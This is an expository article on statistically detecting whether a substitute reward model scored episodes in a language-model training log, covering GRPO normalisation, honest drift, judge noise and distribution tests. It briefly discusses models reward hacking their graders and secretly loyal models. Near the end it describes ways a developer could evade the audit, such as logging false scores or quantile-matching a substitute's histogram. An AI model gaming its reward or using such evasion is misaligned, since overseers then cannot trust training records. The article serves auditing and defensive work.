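# Detecting a substitute reward model from logged scores alone

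## The logged scores and the question put to them

Reinforcement learning is a stage in training a language model. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers apply it to models that can already write fluently, to make them more helpful, better at mathematics and code, or less willing to assist with harm. The grader, which can be anything that turns an answer into a score, largely determines what the model learns at this stage. A developer usually logs the scores and may tell an auditor which grader produced them. The auditor can partly check that claim using the log's statistics, even when nobody can run the grader again.

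### From prompt to update

An episode begins with a prompt, which may be a maths problem, a user's question or a piece of broken code. The model in training writes a response, the grader returns a score for the pair, and the training software adds a line to the score log. The line may also include the training step, the time, the type of task, the response itself and a label for the grader's version. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field manual for people who run such training, has a chapter on auditing rewards and logging them one record per line. The developer's own software writes the version label, so the label only repeats the developer's declaration and can't be used to check it.

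Graders come in two main kinds. A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers typically train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, so that the preferred response gets the higher number. The scale is arbitrary, and only differences between scores are meaningful. An AI judge is a general language model given instructions or a marking scheme. It writes a verdict, and the training software extracts a grade from the text. The judge in *PIPer* (2025), which trained models to write set-up scripts for software, gave grades from −1 for a malformed script to 1 for a perfect one.

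The score then has to become a change in the model. One common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Verma traces to the DeepSeekMath paper. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the software compares each score with the others in its group. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the formula in compact form:

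A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

Here r_i is the score of response i, r̄ is the group's mean score, and σ is the group's standard deviation (SD), the typical distance of a score from the mean. σ includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. The result, A_i, is the response's advantage. Training makes the response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If four responses score 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, the mean is 0.6 and the SD is 0.28, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Adding 0.5 to all four scores leaves the advantages unchanged. Adding 0.5 to the worst response alone raises its advantage from −1.41 to −0.15, so the update hardly discourages it any more. Under a method of this kind, a grader that marks whole groups half a point too high therefore stands out in the raw scores but has no effect on what the model learns. A grader that reorders the responses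 within each group does affect what the model learns, even though the mean and SD of the log may stay the same.

### The audit question, and why nobody simply replays the log

The declared grader is the one the developer says scored every episode, and the auditor asks whether it did. Any other grader that scored an episode is a substitute, whatever the reason, and f is the share of logged episodes that a substitute scored.

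Replay would directly test whether a substitute produced any of the scores. The auditor would run the declared grader again on the logged prompts and responses, and compare the new scores with the old. A sample would be enough. If a substitute scored 2 percent of the episodes, a random sample of 300 would have a 99.8 percent chance of including at least one of them. How easily the auditor could recognise that episode depends on how consistently the declared grader scores the same response, and an AI judge may not be very consistent.

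Cost is less of an obstacle to replaying episodes than it seems. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a study of AI judges that change over time, puts the price of a call to a strong judge at $0.00156, for about 600 tokens (word fragments) of input and 30 of output. At that price, 300 replays cost about 47 cents, and replaying a log of a million short episodes costs about $1,560. If the episodes were a hundred times longer, such as those in which a model works through a large software task, replaying the full log would cost on the order of $100,000, but replaying a sample would still be cheap.

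The other obstacles are harder to overcome with money. A developer may refuse to release the weights, the numbers that make up the reward model, because they are valuable or because outsiders could use them to learn how to fool it. The log may hold scores without responses, either to save storage or to protect the users whose prompts went into training. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) audited its own training logs for signs of cheating, but could search for suspicious code only in the five logs that had kept the code. If the judge was a hosted service that its provider has since retired, even the developer cannot run it.

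### How a substitute gets into a training run

Someone inside the company may want to steer what the model learns. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines a model with a secret loyalty as one that covertly advances a particular actor's interests while appearing to operate normally. Controlling the scores on a well-chosen set of prompts would be one possible way to create such a model.

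Most of the other motives are more ordinary. One is to save money on grading. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, estimates that a general language model can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision as a small specialised one, depending on the model and hardware. An engineer could also make the swap in good faith because a smaller grader is sometimes better. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared graders of 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. In the eight groups of responses examined, the larger of two numeric graders gave nearly the same score to every response within a group, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. The smaller one kept more variation in its scores and produced the strongest model in the comparison.

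Outages and overload are another cause. If the declared judge stops responding during a training run on thousands of processors, the software may send episodes to a second judge until the first returns, rather than leave the processors idle. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists cost-cutting and load balancing among the reasons a company that sells access to language models might also answer with a different model from the one it advertises.

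The substitution can also happen outside the developer's control when the developer rents a judge model through someone else's interface. Li points out that a new version or a revised scoring prompt can change the judge's grades with no announcement. When Li switched a judge from one Gemini model to another, the scores rose by 0.03 to 0.07 on both sets of texts in the study. If the developer declared the old version, the new one is a substitute, even though the developer didn't choose it.

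Leading developers do make accidental errors in scoring, and these can be large. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discloses that a technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought of Claude Mythos Preview, the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer, in about 8 percent of episodes. The same graders were still in use, but they received an input that they should not have had. The error was confined to three areas (computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks), and it also affected the training of two earlier models. It was at least the second independent incident of its kind at the company, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. So a scoring fault can affect a good part of a run and be concentrated in certain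 types of task without anyone intending it.

### Block, random share, selected share

Where the substituted episodes lie in the log matters as much as how many there are. An outage or a version change tends to produce a block, an unbroken stretch of episodes all scored by the substitute. A load balancer that sends every fiftieth request to the substitute produces a random share, spread evenly over the run and over every kind of task. An insider with a purpose, or a rule such as "send the short ones to the cheap model", produces a selected share, in which an episode's content determines which model scores it.

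Cai and colleagues analyse close relatives of the last two in the market for model access. Their dishonest provider either mixes in the cheaper model at random or watches for questions that look like a test and answers those with the genuine model. For a random share, the distribution of logged scores is a simple mixture:

P_log = (1 − f) · P_declared + f · P_substitute

If the substitute scores higher than the declared grader by an average of d, the mean of the log rises by f × d. This is also true of the whole log when the substituted episodes form a block or a selected share, but f is then much higher in some part of the log, and a test aimed at that part has a much larger shift to detect.

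### Null hypothesis, false alarms and power

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the default assumption that the auditor keeps unless the data provide strong evidence against it. Here, the null hypothesis is that the declared grader scored every episode. The test flags the log when a measured quantity exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the probability of a flag when no substitution took place, and power is the probability of a flag when one did. Lowering the threshold raises both the false-alarm rate and power.

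For example, an auditor might have 100 episodes on one topic, and earlier records showing that the declared grader's scores on that topic have a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. If the scores are independent, the mean of 100 of them has an SD of 1/√100, or 0.1, so flagging the topic whenever its mean exceeds 0.165 gives a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If a substitute that scores 0.5 SD higher grades all 100 episodes, this test flags the topic more than 99.9 percent of the time. The detection rate falls to 26 percent if the substitute grades 20 of the episodes, and to 6 percent if it grades 2, which is barely above the false-alarm rate.

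Detection can be harder on real data. Cai and colleagues tested whether samples of text came from a large Llama model or from a mixture of that model and its 8-bit copy, which stores the same weights less precisely to save memory. With a fifth of the samples from the copy, the test's power had already dropped to about its 5 percent false-alarm rate. The copy resembles the original far more closely than a grader with an offset of half an SD resembles the declared one, so the result applies more to near-identical substitutes than to careless ones.

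### A running example

The examples throughout use one set of invented figures. The log holds 1,000,000 episodes, and the declared grader's scores have an SD of 1. A substitute scored 2 percent of the episodes, or 20,000, and its scores are on average 0.5 SD higher than the declared grader's. Even when the declared grader scores every episode, the mean may drift by up to 0.02 SD, for example because the mix of prompts changes.

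The substitute raises the mean of the whole log by 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01 SD. Chance moves the mean of a million independent scores by only about 0.001 SD, so the shift is ten times what chance would explain. But it is also half of what drift unrelated to the substitution could produce, and adding more episodes reduces the chance error without reducing the drift. The shift within a part of the log depends on where the 20,000 substituted episodes fall. If they form one block, the mean inside the block rises by the full 0.5 SD. If they all fall in a topic with 40,000 episodes, that topic's mean rises by 0.25 SD. If they are scattered at random, the mean of every large subset rises by the same 0.01 SD.

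### What developers and auditors have published

Two searches of the preprint literature found no test for grader substitution on a real training log, though a company blog or an auditor's confidential report may contain one. Developers do describe checks on related parts of the process.

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on computers contributed by volunteers around the world, so they had to assume that some contributors would cheat. Their validators recompute part of the work behind each response to confirm that the right model wrote it. They also examine the probabilities of the chosen tokens for signs of a smaller model and reproduce the random seed that assigned the prompts. The paper describes only one check on the reported rewards, a bounds check that rejects values outside a preset range. Rerunning the graders would have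 been easy, because they were programs that check mathematical answers and run tests on code. In the running example, a bounds check would pass nearly all of the 20,000 substituted scores.

Anthropic also monitors episodes during training. It reports that, in a trial of a key component, the monitoring caught about 90 percent of a set of realistic reward hacks, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task. The monitoring could still miss a substitute reward model, because it looks for misbehaviour by the model being trained, and an episode can be well behaved whichever reward model scored it.

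*Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* has the nearest thing to a test on the scores themselves, a self-audit that checked whether the model had learned to fake the output of the tests that graded its code. Besides searching the stored code, the audit looked at the mean reward over time, which moved between 0.46 and 0.73 without the sudden step expected from a successful exploit. That is reasonable evidence against a large, abrupt change, but weak evidence against a substitute that scored only a small share of the episodes. The rewards run from 0 to 1, so a substitute that scored a random 2 percent of the episodes could move the mean by at most 0.02, in a series that swings by 0.27. The paper also shows that a steady total can hide changes in individual results. Between two checkpoints of one run, six test items changed outcome, three in each direction, and the totals stayed identical.

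Most of the usable evidence therefore comes from two related problems: auditing language models sold through an interface and monitoring AI judges in live products. Li examined the usual industry practice for monitoring judges, which is to compare the judge with human labels over a moving window and repeat the test whenever a new observation arrives. Each test had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent, but because the test was repeated so often, the procedure raised an alarm on 75 percent of the streams in which nothing had changed.

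Auditing a finished log differs from both problems. A customer who doubts a provider can send new questions chosen to tell two models apart, and receives whole passages of text, which carry far more information than one number per episode. Li's monitor keeps sending the same human-labelled items to the live judge. The auditor of a log has perhaps a million scores, far more data than most customers would pay to collect, but cannot send new questions to the grader that produced them.

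## Preparing the log and measuring honest variation

The auditor of a finished log can use only what the training software stored. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) searched for reward hacking in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* using logs with just four entries per episode: the training step, the input, the output and the score. Looking for a substitute reward model requires more than these four entries, because scores also move when the prompts, the responses or the software's settings change, and the auditor has to tell these causes apart.

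| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Raw score at full precision, before clipping or normalisation | The quantity to compare |
| Time of scoring, training step, version of the model that wrote the response | Finding blocks; following the model's improvement |
| Prompt and group identifiers | Comparing responses to the same prompt; recomputing advantages |
| Hash of the grader's full input | Recognising an input that recurs |
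| Task type and response length | Comparing like with like |
| Grader version, including its instructions | Dating the changes that the developer declares |
| Sub-scores and their weights | Finding a substitute for one part of the grader |
| Status (fallback, override, left out of the update) | Setting aside scores that a declared rule produced |

A hash is a short string computed from a text, and changing even one character of the text changes the hash. The auditor can use it to recognise a repeated input without reading anyone's prompt. The hash should cover everything the grader received, including the instructions around the response.

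The version label also needs to cover the judge's instructions. *CogEvol* (2026), which trained models to write educational web pages, revised its AI judge's instructions because scores had clustered near the top of the scale, and the new wording spread them out again. A label that named only the judge model would not have shown this change.

The log needs a separate entry for the version of the model in training, because grading and training often run in parallel. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a response can come from a version up to five behind the current one.

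Clipping replaces every score beyond a limit with the limit itself, which hides part of any shift. In the running example, if the scores follow a bell curve and the software clips them at 1 SD above the mean, the substitute's offset shrinks from 0.5 SD to 0.39 SD.

### What normalisation removes

Some logs may hold only the advantages that GRPO computes from the scores. Suppose the declared grader scores four responses 1, 2, 4 and 5. One substitute adds 0.5 to each score, and another doubles each score.

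| Grader | Scores | Mean | SD | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | 1.58 | −1.26, −0.63, 0.63, 1.26 |
| Adds 0.5 | 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.58 | −1.26, −0.63, 0.63, 1.26 |
| Doubles | 2, 4, 8, 10 | 6 | 3.16 | −1.26, −0.63, 0.63, 1.26 |

Every group now has a mean of 0 and an SD of 1 (or is all zeros, if its scores were equal), so the grader's typical level and spread are lost, and a test for a shift in the grader's level can't detect one. The scores still keep the order of the responses and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. In groups of two, only the order is left. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the score pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all become (−0.7071, 0.7071).

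If the software stored each group's mean and SD, the auditor can recover the raw scores by multiplying the advantage by the SD and adding the mean. The advantages depend on the exact formula. The value 0.7071 comes from an SD computed with n − 1 in the denominator; with n, as in the table above, it would be 1. Some methods subtract the mean without dividing by the SD, which preserves the spread of the scores but still removes their average level. The group may also contain more scores than there were attempts. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines an implementation that computes the mean and SD over every step of every attempt at a task, which gives up to about 200 scores from only about four attempts.

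The distribution of advantages can also change even when the grader stays the same. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) found that the histogram of advantages contracts towards zero as a model improves. With right-or-wrong scoring, if 4 of 8 responses are right, each right one gets an advantage of 1. If 7 are right, each right one gets only 0.38, and the wrong one gets −2.65. An auditor who had only the advantages could mistake this change for a new grader.

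Adding or averaging sub-scores loses information even before normalisation. Some of Chen and colleagues' judges score four to six criteria from 1 to 7, and the software combines these sub-scores by geometric mean. If a response earns 4 on each of five criteria and a substitute raises one of them to 5, that sub-score rises by a full point, but the combined score rises only from 4 to 4.18.

### Whether the logged score trained the model

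All of these tests assume that the logged score is the one that trained the model. An honest log can fail this assumption because the software recorded the score before the reward was final. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline at Xiaomi that changes rewards after the tests on the code have run. It sets the reward to zero if the grader confirms that a solution relied on a leaked answer, and then recomputes the group's statistics. It can also adjust rewards for length. A log written before these steps would differ from one written after them. If the log has both scores and advantages, the auditor can recompute some of the advantages from the scores and check whether they match the logged ones.

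That check would catch careless editing but not thorough falsification. A developer could train on a substitute's scores and log the declared grader's scores instead, which would be cheap for short episodes at Li's price for a strong judge. The developer could also submit the log of a different, honest run. A statistical test uses only the file, so identical files give identical results whatever happened in training. Against this kind of falsification, the power of any test equals its false-alarm rate.

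The first method might leave a hint in the learning curve. Wang and colleagues trained models on a judge's score plus a bonus for a planted habit, such as self-praise, and recorded the two parts separately. In the runs where the model learned to exploit the bonus, the total kept rising while the judge's score levelled off or fell. A log with only the judge's scores would show a run that had stopped improving, but many honest runs also do that. Stronger evidence has to come from outside the scores. For example, if the developer deposits hashes of the log with a third party during training, nobody can rewrite it undetected afterwards, although the software could still have written false entries in the first place.

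### Numerical differences

Even when the log is accurate and the declared grader scored everything, the same response can get different scores. One reason is that computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Graders usually process inputs in batches, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software picks the order according to the shape of the computation, so a response may score differently alone than in a batch.

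*Factorized Context Attention* (2026) measured how batch size affected a small Qwen model's scores for the options in multiple-choice questions. For scores of that size, the model's 16-bit number format allowed only steps of 0.125. Processing eight sequences at once instead of one changed the scores by a median of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.75, but running the same batch again reproduced them exactly. The differences therefore depend on batch size, and many scores may change if an engineer changes it halfway through a run.

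Batch size seems to have only a small effect on average scores, even when it changes the agreement rate, which is the share of response pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response labelled as better. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, an article about a widely used test suite for reward models, describes a user's report that one model had agreement rates of 0.429, 0.476 and 0.480 on the same data at batch sizes of 1, 2 and 3. In one of the article's own reruns, going from batch size 1 to 5 raised agreement from 0.431 to 0.477 but changed the mean score of the better responses by less than 0.0001, against an SD of 3.2. This model's average scores for better and worse responses were only 0.09 apart, and Interconnects notes that models with such small gaps are more sensitive to noise. A test that counts reversed pairs therefore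 needs more allowance for batch size than a test on means.

Across all the reruns, batch size changed the mean by less than 0.004 SD, well below the 0.01 SD by which the substitute in the running example raises the mean of the whole log. Using the wrong chat template, the markup that shows a model where each speaker's turn begins, lowered the mean by more than a quarter of an SD, so for an audit, the same weights with a different template count as a different grader. Interconnects also found a software fault that gave five copies of one input in a single batch scores between −1.98 and −2.74.

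AI judges that write out their reasoning probably vary more between runs than reward models that output one number, because a small difference early in the text can change everything after it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compared results for the same instruction across repeated runs. At most 1.5 percent of items changed between right and wrong on tasks with short answers, compared with up to 9.8 percent on maths problems with long answers. Higher numerical precision usually reduces this variation, but not always. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found 32-bit arithmetic the most stable in most of its comparisons, but 16-bit more stable in 4 of 12.

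### Judges that sample their verdicts

Many AI judges also choose their words partly at random. For each of 29 questions, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models 50 times each which of two responses was better. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. About a third of the questions produced no disagreement, while one reached 56 percent. The test was hard because the response pairs were deliberately close in quality. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it.

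A fixed random seed makes a judgement easier to repeat, but the logged verdict is still only one of many possible draws. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024), agreement among three judges ranged from 0.167 to 1 over 100 rounds in which only the seed varied.

Other judges have been much steadier. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) scored identical outputs three times and found very small differences for most models. In *WebCoder* (2026), which trained a model to build web pages, judge noise had an SD of about 0.008, while rewards within a group had an SD of 0.078. The noise therefore made up roughly 1 percent of the variance. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, a judge's scores for the same answer had an SD of 0.043 to 0.054 over ten repeats, depending on the measure. The SD across three judges was 0.100 to 0.221.

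Averaging many scores helps an auditor because it reduces the random noise in individual scores. With an SD of 0.05 per score, the mean of 40,000 scores has a standard error of only 0.00025. Averaging doesn't reduce a consistent difference between two judges, but it doesn't reduce honest drift either.

The log alone can't show how noisy the judge is. Chen and colleagues split the variance of the scores within a group into two parts:

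σ²_observed = σ²_responses + σ²_judge

The first part comes from real differences between responses and the second from the judge's inconsistency. Training scores each response once, so the log records only the sum. To measure the second part, Chen and colleagues had the judge score a fixed sample several times before they chose that judge for training. *AgentOmnia* (2026) likewise includes the variance of repeated scores among its checks on reward models. An auditor should ask whether the developer kept such records, because they could be used to measure the declared grader's inconsistency without replaying the log.

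### Declared exceptions

Training pipelines have rules for handling faulty scores. If the grader returns an unusable ranking, Dong and colleagues' system keeps the ordinary test results. It also removes attempts that failed because of the infrastructure, and drops whole groups if the task itself was broken. Chen and colleagues set a drafting score to zero if the response isn't the type of document requested. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) uses several judges and leaves out of the update any response on which they disagree strongly.

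A rule the developer declared in advance is part of the declared grader, so the scores it produces aren't substitutions. An undeclared fallback to another judge is still a substitution. The status field lets the auditor exclude exceptional scores from the main comparison and count them separately. Without it, a rise in fallbacks during a busy week could look like a new grader. The auditor should also check how often and when exceptions occur, because a rule declared for rare failures shouldn't account for a tenth of the log.

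### Changing prompts and a changing model

The mix of prompts can move the mean even if every score is reproducible. Chen and colleagues combined collections of tasks whose rewards had different scales and variances. If the average scores of two task types differ by 1 SD, moving 2 percent of the episodes from one type to the other shifts the log's mean by 0.02 SD, which equals all the honest drift assumed in the running example. The mix can also change automatically. Dong and colleagues keep only groups that contain both passing and failing attempts, so a task drops out once the model always passes it.

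Training is meant to raise the scores, so a steady rise is expected. A sudden rise can also happen under an unchanged judge if the model discovers a way to exploit it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In nearly all of those runs, the share of responses using the exploit then increased by at least 40 percent over the next 100 steps. Reading the responses, if the log includes them, is the best way to tell whether a sudden rise came from an exploit or a change of judge.

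Different types of task also improve at different rates. Chen and colleagues plotted rewards for politically contentious questions and found different curves for strongly and moderately contentious ones. A widening gap between two topics' rewards is weak evidence of a substitute unless the auditor knows how rewards for those topics changed in honest runs.

### Setting a threshold over many honest settings

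The declared grader's honest score distribution varies with batch size, prompt mix, stage of training and other settings, and the auditor may not know which settings applied at a given moment. The null hypothesis therefore has to be that the declared grader scored every episode under some honest setting. This is called a composite null because it covers a range of possible distributions.

To set a threshold, the auditor lists the plausible settings and collects honest samples from each, equal in size to the stretches of log under test. For each setting c, the auditor then finds q(c), the value that the test statistic exceeds in only 5 percent of the honest samples. The threshold is the largest of these values:

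τ = max q(c)

If the real setting is on the list, the false-alarm rate is at most 5 percent, apart from errors in estimating q(c). A single cut-off from the pooled samples wouldn't guarantee this for each setting. With equal numbers of samples from ten settings, an overall false-alarm rate of 5 percent could mean 50 percent in one setting and none in the other nine. An incomplete list can also raise the false-alarm rate. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to companies selling access to models, and leaving out five legitimate settings raised the false-alarm rate for one honest provider to 27 percent.

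In the running example, chance moves the mean of a topic with 40,000 episodes by about 0.005 SD. Suppose three honest settings have upward drifts of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 SD. Their 5 percent limits are 0.008, 0.018 and 0.028, so the auditor flags the topic only if its mean rises by more than 0.028 SD. If all 20,000 substituted episodes fall in that topic, its mean rises by 0.25 SD and the test easily detects them. For the whole log, the threshold is about 0.022 SD, more than twice the 0.01 SD that the substitute adds.

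Honest samples can come from earlier runs with the same grader, or from parts of the current run where there is independent evidence of which model did the scoring. For example, a third party may have replayed that part while the grader was still available, or the possible substitute may not have existed yet. If the auditor has 19 honest stretches from one setting and flags a new stretch only when it exceeds all of them, the false-alarm rate is 5 percent, provided that an honest new stretch is equally likely to take any rank among the 20. Successive stretches of one run usually fail that condition because the scores are rising. Stretches from the same stage of several runs are better. If there is only one run, the auditor has to estimate the trend and subtract it first.

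Normal-looking scores are not a good reason to trust a stretch of the log. If a substitute scored a random 2 percent of both the reference stretch and the rest of the log, both means would rise by 0.01 SD and the difference between them would be zero.

### When no honest stretch is available

Without a trusted stretch, the auditor can compare parts of the log with one another. If most of the log is clean, the median of many stretches gives a reasonable baseline, and a block or concentrated share of substituted episodes stands out against it. Episodes substituted at random at a constant rate don't stand out, because they affect every part equally. If the log splits into two large parts with different scoring, the auditor can tell that something changed but not which part came from the declared grader. The auditor can also check whether repeated inputs were scored consistently.

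The size of the honest drift then becomes an assumption. The auditor can report how much honest drift it would take to explain the result, rather than choosing one value and reporting a yes or no. If the running example's 20,000 substituted episodes form one block, its mean is 0.5 SD above that of its neighbours, and chance accounts for only about 0.01 SD. Honest drift within that block would have to be roughly 0.49 SD to explain the rest, more than 20 times the drift assumed for the whole log. The auditor can then ask the developer for a specific cause, such as a change in the prompts on that date, and look for it in the other fields.

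## Comparing score distributions

If part of the log is trusted, the auditor can compare a histogram of the trusted scores with a histogram of the scores under test. This works on a log that contains only scores, but it can distinguish two graders only if they distribute their scores differently over similar responses.

### How much graders' histograms differ

A reward model's scale is arbitrary, so two models can produce scores at quite different levels. Few of the open reward models of 2024 had bell-shaped score distributions on a common set of test responses, and even fewer had scores centred on zero.

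In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared ten open reward models on a single question: "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary (roughly 128,000 or 256,000 words, word fragments and symbols) as an answer. The score distributions differed widely in scale and range, and even models from the same developer ranked the answers differently. Most of these answers are meaningless, so the study is better evidence that reward models aren't interchangeable than of how much their score distributions would differ in training.

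*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* has figures from actual training runs. Two of its judges read the internal state of a language model and output a probability that the response meets each criterion. A third writes a yes-or-no verdict for each criterion. All three compute the reward as a weighted average over the criteria.

| Judge | Mean reward | Typical SD within a group |
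|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, probabilities | 0.911 | 0.032 |
| 8 billion parameters, probabilities | 1.000 | 0.0005 |
| 8 billion parameters, written verdicts | 0.706 | 0.102 |

Judges are usually assessed by how well they agree with reference labels, and in a separate test on fixed responses, the design of the judge with nearly constant scores agreed best. The judge that writes verdicts can give only a few different totals (eight, if there are seven equally weighted criteria), while the other two can give any value between 0 and 1.

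These figures come from only 32 responses per judge, and each judge scored responses from the model it had trained, so the responses may account for part of the difference. An outside evaluator gave the model trained by the larger probability judge an average of only 0.506 on held-out questions, which suggests that this model had learned to write answers that its judge overrated. An auditor could easily tell the three histograms apart but couldn't attribute the whole difference to the judges.

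### Three distances between two samples

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic compares cumulative shares. Let F(s) be the share of trusted scores at or below s, and G(s) the same share in the stretch under test. The statistic is the largest gap between them at any score:

D = max |F(s) − G(s)|

If the trusted scores are 1, 2 and 3 and the tested scores are 2, 3 and 4, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is 1/3, so D = 1/3. Changing the 4 to 400 leaves D the same.

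Energy distance uses the distances between individual scores. If x and x′ are random draws from the trusted scores, and y and y′ from the tested ones, then:

E = 2 · mean|x − y| − mean|x − x′| − mean|y − y′|

In the small example, the energy distance is 22/9 − 8/9 − 8/9, or 0.67. It equals twice the area under the squared gap between F and G, so it reflects differences across the whole range of scores. Changing the score of 4 to 400 raises it to about 89. This sensitivity to extreme scores helps if the substitute sometimes gives wild scores, but causes trouble if the declared grader does too.

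Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses similarities instead of distances. The auditor chooses a kernel k(a, b), a function that measures how alike two items are, and computes:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

A common kernel for numbers is exp(−(a − b)²/2h²), where the width h sets how close two scores must be to count as similar. MMD² becomes the energy distance when the kernel is −|a − b|. Kernels can also compare texts, or pairs of score and response length, but the KS statistic is hard to extend to more than one variable.

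The three statistics differ in how sensitive they are to changes in level and in spread. The values below are for large samples from normal distributions, with a starting SD of 1 and h = 1.

| Change | KS | Energy | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.140 | 0.047 |
| SD rises to 1.5 | 0.097 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Scores needed to detect the wider spread, relative to the higher mean | 4.2 times | 2.5 times | 1.4 times |

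The last row is approximate. It follows from chance differences shrinking with the square root of the sample size for KS, and with the sample size itself for the other two. An auditor who expects a substitute with a different spread should therefore not rely on KS alone.

### Shuffling labels to get a p-value

To judge whether a distance is larger than chance would produce, the auditor pools the two samples, shuffles the labels "trusted" and "tested" at random, and computes the distance again. Repeating this 999 times shows how large the distance tends to be when the labels are random. The p-value is the share of all 1,000 distances, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one. If 12 shuffled distances are at least that large, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

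This procedure works for any of the three statistics and any score distribution, but it assumes that every score could equally well have carried either label. Responses to the same prompt tend to have similar scores, so the auditor has to keep each prompt's scores together when shuffling. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of how reward models select responses across prompts, used human ratings in which 26 percent of the variance lay between prompts. If a grader's scores followed the same pattern and came in groups of eight, shuffling them individually would raise the false-alarm rate of a test on the mean from a nominal 5 percent to about 24 percent.

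A small p-value is evidence only that the distributions differ. Honest drift can also cause a difference, so the auditor still has to compare the distance between the two distributions with the distances between honest stretches of the log.

### Model Equality Testing

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) applied MMD to the closely related problem of checking whether companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models run the weights Meta released. The auditor collects answers from the company and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets come from the same distribution.

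Each set of prompts in the main simulations consisted of 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model continued for up to 50 tokens. The kernel compared only answers to the same prompt, counting the positions at which they had the same token. The altered models were copies either stored at lower precision or given a watermark, a statistical pattern that makes a model's text recognisable. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Power was much lower against 16-bit copies, which differ least from the original.

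Entirely different models were easier to detect. Even on the harder problem of comparing characters instead of tokens, the test had 100 percent power to detect every swap except those within the Llama family. Power was 75 percent for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. A substitute from the same family as the declared grader might likewise be harder to detect than an unrelated one.

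Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies in summer 2024. Each endpoint was one Llama model offered by one company. They accepted either full or 16-bit precision as honest, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed significantly from both. The test flagged 11 of the 31. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, although it's impossible to tell from the distance alone what the company had changed.

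An auditor with a score log has less information per episode than this test used. Gao and colleagues point out that if the kernel considers only whether an answer passes an automatic check, the MMD can be zero even when the two models differ. A single score also leaves out most of what a judge's written verdict contains, and the log rarely has many responses to the same prompt from both the trusted stretch and the stretch being tested. The log's advantage is its size. It may hold a million scores, while the simulations used about 250 answers from each source.

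### Detecting a complete substitution

Suppose the substitute in the running example scored the whole stretch under test, and both graders' scores follow bell curves with an SD of 1. The largest gap between the cumulative curves is midway between the two means. At or below that midpoint are 59.87 percent of the declared grader's scores and 40.13 percent of the substitute's, so D = 0.197.

For two large samples of n scores each, with few ties, the 5 percent critical value of D is approximately:

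1.36 · √(2/n)

The critical value equals 0.197 when n is about 95. With 95 scores in each sample, the test would detect the substitute at least about half the time, because sampling error is as likely to widen the gap at the midpoint as to narrow it. With 200 scores in each sample, the critical value drops to 0.136 and power rises to about 90 percent.

A complete substitution of this kind is therefore easy to detect in a log of ordinary size. The textbook critical value shrinks as the samples grow, so in larger logs even honest drift can exceed it. A drift of 0.02 SD gives a D of 0.008, which exceeds the critical value once each sample has more than about 58,000 scores. The auditor should therefore set the threshold from honest stretches, as before. Even if the threshold were 0.02, more than twice the D from drift alone, the substitute's gap would be nearly ten times the threshold. If the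 substitute scored only a random fraction f of the stretch, the gap would be f times its full size.

### Matching the declared histogram

A developer can remove the difference in histograms without changing the substitute's preferences. Given a sample of scores from each grader, the software replaces every substitute score with the declared grader's score at the same percentile:

s′ = F⁻¹(G(s))

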